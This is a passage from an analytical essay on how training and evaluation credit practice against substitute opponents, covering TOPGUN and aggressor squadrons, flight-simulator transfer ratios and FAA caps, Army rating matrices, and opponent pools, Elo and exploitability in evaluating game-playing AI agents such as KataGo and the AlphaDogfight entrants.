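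Red Flag, a large exercise at Nellis, was based on research showing that most combat losses happened in a pilot's first ten missions. In 1975, a group of Air Force officers proposed giving pilots the equivalent of those ten missions in peacetime, using the aggressors and an instrumented range. The commander of Tactical Air Command approved the plan, and the first exercise took place six months later.

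Choosing a substitute requires knowing how the real aircraft performs. The United States had a MiG-21 to examine, and the Foreign Technology Division reported on it in *Project Have Doughnut*, with contributions from Tactical Air Command and the Navy. A T-38 is small and hard to see, like the MiG-21, and has much of its speed and turning ability. Its pilot can also copy the enemy's formations and habits.

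But a T-38 carries no missiles, and its radar echo, climb and acceleration differ from a MiG's. The largest omission is the ground controller who guides the MiG into position unseen. If both pilots know that a fight is about to begin, the exercise leaves out the surprise attacks in which many American crews were shot down. An air force can simulate these attacks, but it needs ground controllers and unannounced engagements as well as the right aircraft.

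Substitute opponents can also be too good. Navy pilots returning from a second combat tour told interviewers that meeting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". A pilot's record against the Top Gun instructors would have understated how well he would do in combat.

### The exchange ratio

The usual proof that all this worked is the exchange ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each aircraft lost. Angevine gives these figures.

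| Period | Force | MiGs shot down | Aircraft lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1965 to July 1966 | Navy, against MiG-17s | 9 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| October 1967 to October 1968 | Navy | 9 | 6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1965 to 1968 | Both services | 118 | 55 | 2.1 to 1 |
| January 1972 to January 1973 | Navy F-4 squadrons | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| January 1972 to January 1973 | Air Force | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 |

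Other accounts put the Navy's ratio before TOPGUN between about 2.3 to 1 and 3.7 to 1. Such differences can arise because the ratio depends on the dates and on whose aircraft are counted, as the table shows. For the later period, HistoryNet gives 13 to 1 and attributes it to "Topgun training and other measures". The 12 to 1 figure is easier to check because the two counts behind it are known. *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* (2008) uses the same counts but calls the result a twenty-four-fold increase in effectiveness. That is wrong if effectiveness means the exchange ratio, because 12 to 1 is eight times the Navy's ratio in the last 13 months of Rolling Thunder and four times its ratio in the first part of the war.

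These counts are uncertain. The U.S. Air Force knew its own losses but had to infer the enemy's, even though it credited a victory only with support such as witness testimony, gun-camera film or a report of wreckage. Angevine's figures for 1967 and 1968 also conflict. He credits the Air Force alone with 27 MiGs from October 1967 through March 1968, but both services together with only 24 over a longer period that includes those months.

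The Navy's ratio is also very sensitive to luck because it had only two losses. One more loss would have made it 8 to 1, and one fewer 24 to 1. If we treat the 26 aircraft shot down across both sides as independent trials, a 95% Wilson interval for the underlying ratio has bounds of about 3 to 1 and 46 to 1.

Even so, chance alone is a poor explanation for the change from 9 and 6 to 24 and 2. By Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, an improvement at least that large would occur about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. But the Navy ordered Ault's review because of a bad period, and results tend to improve after an unusually bad period anyway. With the 9 and 3 from the first part of the war as the baseline, the probability is about 17%.

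### Other explanations for the Navy's record

*Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* cites Barry Watts, a defence analyst who considers the Navy's two periods about as close to a controlled experiment as actual combat allows. The Air Force strengthens the argument by serving as a rough control group. It fought in the same war, largely with F-4s, but had no equivalent of TOPGUN until its aggressors arrived in October 1972. Its ratio stayed near 2 to 1, and an advantage as large as the Navy's would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

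But the two services also differed in other ways, and the most important difference may have been their missiles. The Navy's new version of the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, scored 23 kills in 50 firings, or 46%. The Air Force's newest version scored four kills in 31 attempts, or 13%. At that rate, the Navy's 50 firings would have produced six or seven kills, and its kill ratio would have been nearer 4 to 1. This calculation probably overstates the missile's effect, because the Navy's success also depended on where its crews fired from. TOPGUN taught them to fire from good positions and to prefer the Sidewinder to the unreliable Sparrow. But those lessons were about American missiles, and TOPGUN could have taught them without a substitute MiG.

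Navy crews also benefited from better warning, because controllers on ships off the coast used radar and intercepted enemy radio traffic to help them. The Air Force had no equally effective system until late July 1972, when it opened a centre called Teaball that combined similar information. From then until the end of the war, it shot down almost four MiGs for each aircraft it lost, with six losses. By subtraction, it had shot down about 25 MiGs and lost 18 aircraft earlier in the year, a ratio of roughly 1.4 to 1. The improvement began more than two months before the first aggressor squadron existed. Luck and changes in the enemy's behaviour may also have contributed to it.

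The Air Force also sent less experienced pilots into combat as the war went on, because it wanted every pilot to serve one tour before anyone had to serve a second. Its average fighter pilot over North Vietnam had more than 500 hours in his type of aircraft in 1965 and 240 by June 1968. The Navy kept sending experienced crews back. The loss figures may also not be equivalent, because Angevine's Navy figure covers F-4 squadrons, while his Air Force figure covers aircraft in general.

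The enemy's choices also affect the results. The Institute for Defense Analyses counted 47 confirmed or probable MiG kills in the 23 months before March 1967, and 37 in about six weeks that spring. In those weeks, American aircraft began bombing North Vietnamese airfields, and some F-4s received guns. A training program that happened to begin in April 1967 would have looked very successful.

The comparison with Korea, which made the results in Vietnam look so alarming, has a similar flaw. War on the Rocks contrasts a ratio of 10 to 1 in Korea with 2 to 1 in Vietnam. The familiar Korean figure covers only fights between the American F-86 Sabre and the MiG-15, and leaves out the bombers and older jets that MiGs also shot down. The Vietnam figure includes losses of all kinds of American aircraft, and 151 of the 248 encounters in the Red Baron study involved the F-105, which was mainly a bomber.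 Some of the apparent decline therefore comes from counting different things. The ratio also rose during the Korean War, long before TOPGUN. Angevine gives 4.7 to 1 for the Air Force from 1950 to 1952 and 13.9 to 1 from 1952 to 1953.

Angevine concludes that training was probably the key difference in 1972. Air Force F-4 crews, who had no reason to flatter the Navy, offer some support. They told interviewers after the war that the Navy's training was the most important reason for its higher exchange ratio. Angevine's conclusion seems fair, but the training combined new opponents with expert teaching, missile practice and time spent on only air combat. The exchange ratio therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the opponents.

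### Opponents for stealth fighters

The problem has returned with the F-22 and F-35, which are hard to detect by radar. Their pilots have trained against older aircraft such as the F-15, F-16 and T-38. Zumwalt, who had been responsible for providing realistic opponents at the Air Force's Weapons School, concluded in a 2015 thesis that F-22 and F-35 pilots did not meet enough representative threats in flight. He judged their training by the requirement to defeat the previous generation of fighters, such as Russia's MiG-29 and Su-27, and worried that pilots would take the wrong lessons into combat. This was his own opinion, not an official finding.

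The expected enemy has changed since then, because China now has a stealth fighter, the J-20, in service. In 2022, the Air Force reactivated an aggressor squadron at Nellis and equipped it with F-35s. An F-35 pilot who fights this squadron practices against his own type of aircraft, as F-4 crews did in the early 1960s. But an F-35 may represent a J-20 better than a T-38 does, because it is also hard to find on radar. The F-35 is still smaller than the J-20 and has different sensors and missiles, so pilots could again learn tactics that beat the substitute but would fail against the enemy.

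Stealth fighters are also expensive to fly, which limits how many can act as opponents. Simulators can supply more opponents, including enemy aircraft that the United States doesn't have. But Zumwalt found that the simulated opponents available to F-22 and F-35 pilots did not react dynamically enough, so even a simulator with the right aircraft may lack a realistic enemy pilot.

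## How training organisations count substitute practice

Dissimilar air combat training gave pilots better practice opponents. Many training organisations instead keep an imperfect substitute, usually because it is cheaper or safer, and limit how much credit trainees get for using it. Flight schools provide good evidence on how much credit to give, because researchers can count the hours a student still needs in an aircraft after practising in a simulator.

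### The transfer effectiveness ratio

In 1971, Stanley Roscoe, an aviation psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a measure called the transfer effectiveness ratio. It is the number of aircraft hours that a simulator saves, divided by the number of hours students spend in the simulator. In the notation of Yoon (2019),

$$\text{TER} = \frac{C - E}{E_{\text{simulator}}}$$

where $C$ is the number of aircraft hours students need to reach a set standard without a simulator, $E$ is the number they need with one, and $E_{\text{simulator}}$ is the number of simulator hours.

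Suppose, with invented numbers, that students need 45 hours in the aircraft if they never use a simulator, and 40 if they first spend 10 hours in one. The ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours is (45 − 40)/10, or 0.5. A school that counts simulator time hour for hour would credit 10 hours for practice that replaced only 5. If it certified everyone at 45 credited hours, a student with 10 simulator hours could stop after 35 hours in the aircraft, 5 fewer than she needs.

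Hour-for-hour credit for $n$ simulator hours overstates their value by $n(1 - \text{TER})$ hours. The credit is accurate if the TER is 1 and too low if it is above 1. The TER can be negative if the simulator teaches habits that students have to unlearn in the aircraft.

The calculation depends on an outside criterion, here a flight test in a real aircraft. A simulator test would not work, because students who had practiced in the simulator would have an advantage that might not carry over to flying.

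The ratio usually falls as simulator hours rise. A student can learn to read the instruments and follow the procedures for approaching an airfield in her first few hours. Further hours mostly repeat this material, and she may have to practise the skills she still lacks, such as judging her height just before landing, in the aircraft. Roscoe therefore distinguished the cumulative ratio, which averages over all simulator hours, from the incremental ratio, which covers only the latest ones.

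### The Illinois experiment

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured this decline among beginners on the university's private pilot course. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft, alongside flying lessons in a Piper Cherokee. Instructors chose when to use the trainer hours and what to practice in them. The researchers then compared how many hours students in each group had flown when they passed their final flight check.

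| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours | Hours saved | Cumulative ratio | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.42 | | | |
| 3 | 13 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Counting each trainer hour as one hour of flying would have understated the flying time saved by about two hours for the three-hour group, been almost exactly right for the seven-hour group, and overstated it by 3.5 hours for the 11-hour group. The last four of those 11 hours saved only 0.69 hours of flying in total.

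The savings seem to be approaching a ceiling. The formula $7.5(1 - e^{-0.39x})$, where $x$ is the number of trainer hours, gives savings of 5.2, 7.0 and 7.4 hours for the three groups. If this pattern continued, a student who spent 40 hours in the trainer would save only about 7.5 hours of flying. But a curve with two adjustable constants fits three points fairly easily, so the formula only illustrates the pattern.

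Povenmire and Roscoe also worked out when more time in the trainer stopped saving money. With an instructor, an hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft cost $22, so another trainer hour was worthwhile only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an aircraft hour. They calculated that the saving fell below this level between the fourth and fifth trainer hours. At those prices, training a successful student cost an average of about $999 with no trainer time, $934 with three hours and $1,010 with eleven.

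Yoon reports that in 1980 and 1981 an hour in a military aircraft simulator cost on average 5.9% as much as an hour in the aircraft. At that relative cost, even the GAT-1's last four hours would have been worth buying, since each saved 0.17 of an aircraft hour. Each hour would still have deserved only 0.17 of an hour's credit, because a lower price does not make the practice more like flying.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact ratios than their reported precision would suggest. If the trainer had no effect, differences this large between the four groups' times to pass would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. But the course calendar kept students' passing times artificially close together, which makes such differences look more reliable. Povenmire and Roscoe therefore also fitted a line to each student's scores on successive flight checks to estimate when that student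 reached the required standard. This measure gave similar savings of 4.59, 6.22 and 7.19 hours, but differences that large would arise by chance 29% of the time.

The researchers also left students who failed out of the averages. In the three-hour group, 13 of 14 students passed, compared with 10 of 17 in the 11-hour group. Chance could explain the difference, but if the students who failed in the 11-hour group were the slower learners, the average for the rest would overstate the trainer's benefit.

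A school cannot safely copy another school's ratio either. In a similar experiment at Illinois in 1969, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 hours of flying, a ratio of about 1. Again, this difference could be luck, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the trainer really had become less effective. By 1972 the trainers often broke down and instructors had lost their enthusiasm for them. Instructors also preferred to fly in the pleasant autumn weather and kept the trainer for bad days, by which time some students had already finished most of their lessons in the aircraft. Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it difficult to draw clear conclusions about the best use of such devices.

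### Caps on simulator hours

American rules for pilot certificates credit simulator time hour for hour up to a limit, and not at all beyond it. The federal regulation *Aeronautical experience* (eCFR, as of July 2026) requires an applicant for a private pilot certificate in a single-engine airplane to have at least 40 hours of flight time. Normally, up to 2.5 of these hours can be simulator training, or 5 if the student takes the course at a specially certificated training centre. The simulator has to represent the right kind of aircraft, and an authorised instructor has to give the training.

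The cap limits the error even if nobody knows the ratio. If simulator practice were worthless, the rule would overstate a student's flying experience by at most 2.5 hours, or about 6% of the 40 required. If it were as useful as the first three hours in the GAT-1, the rule would give it too little credit. Students can practise in a simulator for longer, which may help them pass the flight test sooner, but the extra hours don't reduce the required flying any further.

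The minimum number of hours is a rough guide to skill. In the Illinois experiment, students passed their final check after between 25.6 and 53.7 hours in the aircraft, and those who passed before meeting the official minimum had to keep flying until they met it. The flight test checks whether a student can fly to the standard, but it is short, so the required hours ensure some experience of things it may not cover.

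For the instrument rating, which lets pilots fly in cloud, the limits are much higher. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set new limits in 2016 in its rule *Aviation Training Device Credit for Pilot Certification*. AVweb's *FAA Increases Sim-Time Limit* reports that students can count up to 10 hours in basic devices and 20 in advanced ones, with a combined maximum of 20. That is half of the 40 hours of instrument time the rating normally requires. At schools with an FAA-approved course, the limit rose from 10% of creditable time to 25% in basic devices and 40% in advanced ones, with a combined maximum of 40%.

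The FAA said it wanted the rules to match what modern devices can do. Higher limits also make sense because a pilot in cloud flies by the instruments, which a ground device can reproduce more easily than the view from the window or the feel of a landing. However, the caps are not measured ratios. The twentieth hour in an advanced device earns as much credit as the first, although the Illinois results suggest that it may be worth much less.

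The private pilot rule also requires particular kinds of flying. A student normally needs three hours of night training in the aircraft, including ten takeoffs and ten landings, as well as training on longer flights away from her home airfield and ten hours of flying solo. A hundred extra daylight hours with an instructor would not make up for missing any of these. This protects against construct underrepresentation, because a student can't earn the certificate entirely under the easiest conditions.

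### The Army's assessment matrix

The US Army relies more heavily on required conditions when it rates a unit's ability to carry out a task such as an attack. It rates the unit as trained (T), practiced (P) or untrained (U). Evaluators mark each step of the task GO or NO GO on a training and evaluation outline. A table in the outline, the Objective Task Evaluation Criteria Matrix, sets out the conditions and results that each rating requires.

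According to the Army National Guard's *Company Training Management* (2024), the matrix covers the kind of enemy and surroundings, the training environment, the share of the unit's leaders and soldiers who take part, and whether the unit has had an external evaluation in the past 12 months. For a T rating, the unit needs a GO on every critical step and on 80% of the steps its leaders have to perform.

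The *Scout Platoon Recon Handover Guide*, an outline for one reconnaissance task, gives an older version of the rating matrix with two intermediate ratings, T- and P-. To earn a full T, a platoon must have at least 85% of its required leaders and 80% of its required soldiers present, and must perform at least 91% of the steps correctly. The matrix also distinguishes night from day, and an enemy that reacts from one that stays put. A platoon can practice on computers in the early stages, but it needs live field training to earn a T or T-.

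Read strictly, such a matrix gives a unit the lowest of the ratings it has earned on the separate criteria:

$$R = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k)$$

where $r_1$ might be the highest rating that the training environment allows and $r_2$ the rating that the unit's share of correct steps has earned. Suppose a platoon performs 98% of the steps correctly, but only in a simulator. An average would let the 98% compensate for the easier conditions, whereas the minimum keeps the platoon below T- until it performs the task in the field. Each such condition is a hurdle, a requirement that a unit has to meet before its other successes count, and some AI benchmarks use hurdles too.

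The U.S. Army has a similar rule for weapons. *FM 7-0* (2021), its main training manual, recommends that soldiers prepare in a simulator when time on the firing range is short. But according to the Army National Guard, they normally can't qualify in one. The exceptions are certain guided anti-tank missiles, and even with those, units should fire live when possible. Under this rule, soldiers can benefit from simulator practice, but the Army doesn't count it as evidence that they can shoot.

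The matrix leaves room for judgement. The U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024) describes the evaluator's rating as an opinion and only a starting point for the unit's commander, who also considers other feedback. The commander can raise the rating one level after discussing it with the next higher commander, and can lower it without that discussion, which is sensible because commanders have more to gain from high ratings. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025) presents the matrix mainly as a tool for planning exercises. A T is therefore good evidence of performance in demanding conditions only if the commander hasn't used this discretion to bypass those conditions.

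External evaluators reduce this problem. They come from outside the unit's chain of command, and the commander two levels above the unit directs and pays for the evaluation. Their findings expire after twelve months because units lose skills as soldiers leave and equipment changes.

### Which flights count, and for how long

Military pilots have to keep practicing after they qualify, so their services need rules about which flights count. The US Air Force's Ready Aircrew Program sets the number of training sorties a fighter pilot must fly each year. A sortie counts only if the pilot practices a combat mission or part of one. A routine flight to another base adds hours to the pilot's logbook but does not count towards the requirement. Squadrons also check how much a pilot has flown in the past one and three months, so a pilot can't do all the year's flying in the spring and remain fully qualified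 until the following winter.

The Marine Corps sets an interval for each event in its flight syllabus, and a pilot who doesn't repeat the event within that interval loses current credit for it. To limit the amount of flying, the Corps also uses chaining, in which an advanced event renews a pilot's credit for certain simpler ones. For example, a successful night attack against defended targets might renew credit for a basic daytime bombing flight.

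Chaining works if the advanced event requires every skill the simpler one does. If the pilot in the example uses only guided bombs at night, he may never practice the manual aiming that the daytime flight was supposed to maintain, but his record would still show him as current. Letting a simpler event renew an advanced one is riskier, because an easy flight rarely includes everything a hard one requires.

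Civilian rules sometimes let one kind of experience count as another. An applicant for an American airline transport pilot certificate who has made at least 20 night takeoffs and landings can count each additional one as an hour of night flying, up to 25 hours. A takeoff and landing take much less than an hour, so the rule credits more time than the pilot spent practising. That could be reasonable if landing is the hardest part of flying at night. Someone who uses the full allowance has had less practice at navigating long distances in the dark, but the cap limits how much of that practice can be replaced.

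### Qualifications that misled

In 1991 the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) concluded that the Army's evaluations of its units' proficiency were not always reliable, despite formal rules. The newer matrix now in use makes the conditions of an exercise easier to see. But it still depends on evaluators applying the standards honestly, and a unit's rating affects the reputation of the officers who report it.

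Police firearms tests can be checked against real shootings, because departments record the results. In 2008 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reviewed firearms training in the New York City Police Department. It found that between 1998 and 2006 officers hit with about 18% of their shots in gunfights, and about 30% when nobody shot back. To qualify, officers have to hit the target with most of their shots on a range, so a passing score is a poor estimate of their accuracy in a real encounter.

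Range targets are usually well lit and at a known distance, while a person in a gunfight moves, hides and shoots back. Range tests are still useful, because an officer who can't hit a paper target will probably do even worse in a gunfight. A failure is therefore informative, like the pilot's loss to a squadron mate. The officers who end up in gunfights may also differ from the average officer, so the gap between the two hit rates isn't an exact measure of how much range tests overstate skill in a gunfight.

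In medical exams, checklists can miss differences in expertise that show up in examiners' overall ratings. In 1999 Brian Hodges and colleagues compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors as they interviewed actors playing patients. Examiners ticked off questions and actions on a checklist and also gave overall ratings. The experienced doctors did better than the others on the overall ratings but no better on the checklist.

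A likely explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and ask the few questions that matter, while students work through a standard list. If so, the checklist rewards thoroughness more than expertise and understates the experts' ability relative to the students'. But the overall ratings also have a weakness, because a doctor's confident manner may impress the examiner.

The Army's lists of GO and NO GO steps could have the same fault if a skilled unit reaches its objective in an unusual way. The Army reduces this risk by letting units choose how to carry out each step and by also asking evaluators for an overall rating. As a result, two evaluators may disagree about the same performance.

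### What each rule costs

The pilot who won 13 engagements against squadron mates and two against representative opponents shows how these rules differ. Suppose her squadron requires 15 credits for proficiency. If every win earns one credit, she qualifies. The squadron could instead discount the wins over squadron mates and cap the credit they earn. Write $m$ for her wins against representative opponents, $n$ for her other wins, $d$ for the discount rate and $K$ for the cap. Her credit is then

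$$m + \min(dn, K)$$

With a discount rate of 0.25 and no cap, she has 2 + 3.25, or 5.25 credits. She could still qualify without beating another representative opponent by raising her wins over squadron mates from 13 to 52. A discount alone therefore does not prevent someone from qualifying mostly through easy practice. Setting the rate properly also takes a lot of work, because someone has to measure how much the easy practice is worth, and that value can change with the course and the instructors.

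Under a cap of 5 credits, she would need at least ten wins against representative opponents to qualify, however often she beat her squadron mates. Similarly, the 2.5-hour cap for private pilots normally leaves at least 37.5 hours that students must fly. Regulators can set a cap without measuring a ratio, but useful practice beyond the limit earns no credit. They also have to notice when a better simulator appears and change the cap, as the FAA did for instrument training.

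Required conditions give the most direct protection, but a squadron that can run only a few representative engagements will misjudge some pilots. Suppose it requires at least three wins in six. A pilot who would win half in the long run would fail about 34% of the time, while one who would win only a third would pass about 32% of the time. Having several separate requirements also gives a capable pilot more ways to fail through bad luck.

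If credit expires after six months, each pilot has to earn it twice a year, which leaves less time for other pilots to train against the small jets that play the enemy. A longer interval requires less repetition but leaves more pilots with records that no longer describe their skills. To choose the interval well, the squadron would have to retest pilots after different breaks and measure how quickly their win rate against representative opponents falls.

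## Choosing opponents for AI systems in games and simulated combat

A squadron has to limit how often it uses representative opponents, because every engagement takes an aircraft and a pilot. A developer testing a game-playing program can often run thousands of games overnight, so luck affects the program's win rate much less. Most of the error in the win rate then comes from the choice of opponents.

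### A win rate depends on the pool

Suppose an AI system beats weak opponents 95% of the time, average ones 60% and strong ones 10%. Its overall win rate depends on how many of each it plays.

| Opponents | Agent's win rate | Share of pool A | Share of pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| Middling | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Agent's overall win rate | | 83% | 23.5% |

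The overall rate is a weighted average, like the pilot's mixed record. Write $p_j$ for the agent's win rate against opponents of kind $j$, $w_j$ for their share of the test games and $t_j$ for their share of the games the agent will really play. The overstatement is then

$$\sum_j (w_j - t_j)\,p_j$$

If an agent's real opponents resemble pool B, testing it against pool A overstates its win rate by 59.5 percentage points. A developer who recorded the win rate against each of the three kinds of opponent can correct this by reweighting the rates to match the real mix. Reweighting doesn't help if the real opponents include a kind that pool A lacks.

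The pool of opponents can also change which of two agents looks better. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested programs that play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, in a version without negotiation. Each game had one copy of a program and six copies of another, so a program no better than its opponents would score 14.3% on average. Against six copies of Blueprint, which imitates human play, BRBot scored 69.3% and SearchBot scored 52.7%. But BRBot calculates the best reply to Blueprint. A developer who tested only against Blueprint would have chosen BRBot, although SearchBot did better when the two played each other. One SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots, while one BRBot scored 11.1% against six SearchBots.

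Test conditions can have a similar effect. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui et al., 2025) trained agents for the official tournament format of Pokémon, in which each player brings a team of six creatures. An agent trained with a single team won 92% of its games against an agent trained with 30 teams when both used a team they knew, but only 33% when the teams were unfamiliar.

### What Elo ratings correct

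Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, adjust for the strength of the opponents. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score against B is

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91%. After each game, the rating system adds $k(s - p_A)$ to A's rating, where $s$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $p_A$ is A's expected score, and $k$ controls how quickly ratings change. With $k = 32$, a player gains 3 points for beating an opponent rated 400 points lower and 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

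This corrects for the mixture of opponents in the table. If the agent has a rating of 1500, its three win rates correspond to opponents rated about 990, 1430 and 1880. If those ratings are right, the agent wins as often as the formula predicts in either pool, so its rating stays near 1500.

However, Elo gives less credit for beating weak opponents but makes no adjustment for unrepresentative ones. It predicts every result from one rating per player, so beating a squadron mate would count as much as beating an enemy pilot with the same rating, even if the two fly different aircraft and use different tactics.

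Three of the Pokémon agents, here called A, B and C, show how the assumption can fail. Angliss and colleagues trained A and B against their own past versions, with B starting from an imitation of human players, and used a different method for C. In 100-game matches, A beat B 83 to 17, and B beat C 83 to 17. By the Elo formula, these results put A about 550 points above C, so A should win about 96% of their games, but C beat A 62 to 38. C also lost all 100 games against a simple scripted player that A beat 60 times. The published ratings put B above A, although A won their match easily. Adding more opponents that play like C would raise B's rating and lower A's, so whoever chooses the pool of opponents can change the ranking without either agent playing differently.

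Such cycles are more common in some settings than in others. Results among the Pokémon agents fit a single scale better when the agents had trained with more teams. Before relying on ratings, a developer can check whether they predict the results of individual pairings.

### Exploitability

Exploitability is a measure that does not depend on a pool. It is how much an agent loses to an opponent that plays the best possible response to it, compared with the result that perfect play would guarantee. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing moves), $b(\pi)$ the best response to that policy, $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ the agent's average result against it, and $v^*$ the guaranteed result of perfect play, then

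$$\text{exploitability} = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play means choosing each option a third of the time, and $v^*$ is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and the other options a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game. She still breaks even on average against an opponent who plays perfectly, so playing against a very strong opponent can completely hide a weakness.

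Calculating the best response exactly requires searching the whole game, which is practical only in small games. For larger ones, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, freeze the agent and train a second program to beat it. Because the agent no longer changes, the second program can treat it as part of the environment in an ordinary learning problem. It can also use the agent's policy to predict the agent's moves as it plans. The second program's winnings are a lower limit on the agent's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

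They tried this on Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Their agent, trained with the standard A2C method, lost 0.72 points per game in Leduc poker and 0.655 in Liar's Dice to an opponent that played almost perfectly. A best response would have won about 2.4 and 0.8 points per game (4.78 and 1.58 when summed over both seats). They calculated that the near-perfect opponent won 30% of what it could have won in Leduc poker and 87% in Liar's Dice. The head-to-head result therefore greatly understated how exploitable the agent was in Leduc poker, but was fairly accurate in Liar's Dice. In both games, an agent that moved at random would have been slightly less exploitable than theirs.

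These games are also small enough to check the approximation. The trained opponents reached 93% of the exact figure in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice.

Full-sized poker gives a more dramatic example. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied programs from an annual competition in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In 2016, the top three programs won or lost less than 0.024 big blinds per hand against each other. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.) Lisý and Bowling played some of the leading programs, including those placed second and third, against an opponent they called local best response.

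This opponent uses the program's strategy to work out which cards the program probably holds. It starts with every possible hand equally likely. Each time the program acts, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It then chooses the bet with the highest expected winnings, assuming that if the program doesn't fold at once, nobody will bet again. This is a crude way to play poker, but the programs still lost several big blinds per hand to it, compared with the 0.75 they would have lost by folding every hand immediately.

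Much of the weakness came from a shortcut the programs shared. To make the game small enough to solve, their developers had grouped similar hands and computed one strategy for each group. The competition rarely exposed this weakness because the other leading programs used the same shortcut.

### Superhuman players with simple weaknesses

Such weaknesses can persist even in programs that far surpass human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The best adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

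The adversaries lose to human amateurs at Go. One got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome. The altered version was about as strong in ordinary play, but a new adversary won all 1,048 games against it when KataGo played without looking ahead. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring before KataGo detects the threat. Human experts learned the same method, which also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

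Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three. A test that uses only old attacks can therefore overstate how well a defence works.

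The Pokémon agents were just as exploitable. Angliss and colleagues trained an exploiter against the highest-rated agent for each of four team-set sizes, and after 3 million training steps each exploiter won about 100% of its games. One of these agents had also played people, winning all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against a player who had qualified for the world championships. If its developers had reported only those games, it would have seemed close to expert level.

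Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, compared agents' ratings with their exploitability in the video game *Street Fighter II*. Among agents that played on the left side of the screen, the highest-rated had an Elo rating of 1682 but lost 94% of its rounds to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses. Another agent, rated 600 points lower, lost 96%. By the Elo formula, the higher-rated agent should have beaten the other about 97% of the time, yet the two were almost equally exploitable. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments.

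### Simulated and real dogfights

In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters. According to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, outperformed the agents of seven other companies and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The second-placed team reports in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) that its agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

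The agent won all five fights, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 57% to 100% for its win rate. That estimate applies only to that pilot under those conditions. The pilot had little time to look for a weakness, which strong human players of other games often find only after repeated play.

The trials also left out much of air combat. Each fight was one against one, at close range and with guns only. The simulator gave the agents exact information about the other aircraft, which a real pilot must get from sensors and eyesight. The human pilot wore a virtual reality headset and felt none of the forces of a hard turn. Heron's agent often attacked head-on, which American pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. These omissions were reasonable for a first step. The second-placed team explains that pilots must master basic dogfighting before they advance to missions such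 as escorting other aircraft, and DARPA used the trials to reduce the risks of a larger program that would end in live flights.

Those flights used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force made 21 test flights with safety pilots on board and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software. In September 2023, an AI agent flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other.

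The X-62A flights added real aerodynamics, a human opponent who felt the g-forces, and safety rules that the agent had to obey while manoeuvring. They still involved simulated weapons and a single opponent at close range. The flights are evidence that an agent can dogfight safely in a real aircraft, but they provide no win rate because DARPA did not say who won. The opponent flew the type of aircraft from which the X-62A was built. An agent that will meet a different fighter needs an opponent that imitates it, just as human pilots need aggressor squadrons.

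### Language models in game arenas

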